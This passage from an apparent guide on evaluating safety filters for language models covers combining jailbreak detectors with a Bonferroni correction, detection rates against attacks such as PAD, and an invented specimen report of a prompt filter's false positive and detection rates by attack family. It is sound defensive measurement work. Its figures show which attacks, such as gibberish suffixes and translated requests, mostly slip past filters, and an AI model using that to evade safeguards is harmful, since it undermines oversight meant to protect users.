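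The Bonferroni correction uses this bound to set each detector's false positive rate. To keep the total at or below a with k detectors, the developer sets each rate to a/k. With a 5% target and three detectors, each rate is 1.67%. Bach and colleagues measured a total of 5.1%, slightly over the target, probably because 1.67% of their 450 benign queries is 7.5 and a threshold can only flag a whole number of queries.

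The correction reduces detection. On the model LLaDA-8B, the best signal for the PAD attack caught 24% of attempts when used alone at a 5% false positive rate. The corrected combination caught 14%, because two thirds of the allowed false positives went to signals that hardly respond to PAD. But no single signal worked well against every attack. On the model Dream-7B, the corrected combination caught between 56% and 94% of each of the four attacks tested, while each signal used alone at 5% caught no more than 26% of at least one attack.

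An alternative is to merge the signals into one score with its own threshold, as Anthropic's production system does. Bach and colleagues rescaled each signal by its benign mean and standard deviation, took the highest of the three, and set the threshold at a percentile of that maximum. This uses the whole budget regardless of how the signals are correlated, but in their tests it improved detection by at most 2.5 percentage points. A combination trained on labelled attacks raised detection of PAD on LLaDA-8B from 29% to 57% at a 10% limit, but lowered it on Dream-7B from 91% to 78%.

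### A specimen report

The following report is for an imaginary filter, and all its numbers are invented. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Prompt filter 1.3, tested with one version of the language model; flagged prompts go to a second check |
| Threshold | Log-odds of 2.41; the filter flags scores at or above it |
| Rule | The 100th-highest score of 20,000 benign prompts from the service, for a target of 0.5% |
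| Selection | Best of five training runs, chosen on separate validation data |
| Test data | Prompts from the following month and from other users; not used for training, selection or the threshold |
| Label check | Two people read all 108 flagged prompts labelled benign, without seeing scores; seven were attacks and are left out below |

| Benign source | Flagged | False positive rate | Interval |
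|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 52 of 10,000 | 0.52% | 0.40% to 0.68% |
| Code | 18 of 2,000 | 0.90% | 0.57% to 1.42% |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 31 of 500 | 6.2% | 4.4% to 8.7% |

| Attack family | Flagged | Detection rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by people | 171 of 200 | 85.5% | 80% to 90% |
| Translated requests (40 requests, ten versions each) | 148 of 400 | 37% | 27% to 48%, with an effective sample size of 73 |
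| Gibberish suffixes | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Adaptive attacks: five people, 100 hours in total, who saw only whether the filter flagged a prompt | 63 of 150 | 42% | None, because later attempts built on earlier ones |

| Attacks in traffic | Precision, if all attacks are jailbreaks written by people and all other traffic is ordinary chat |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
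| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |
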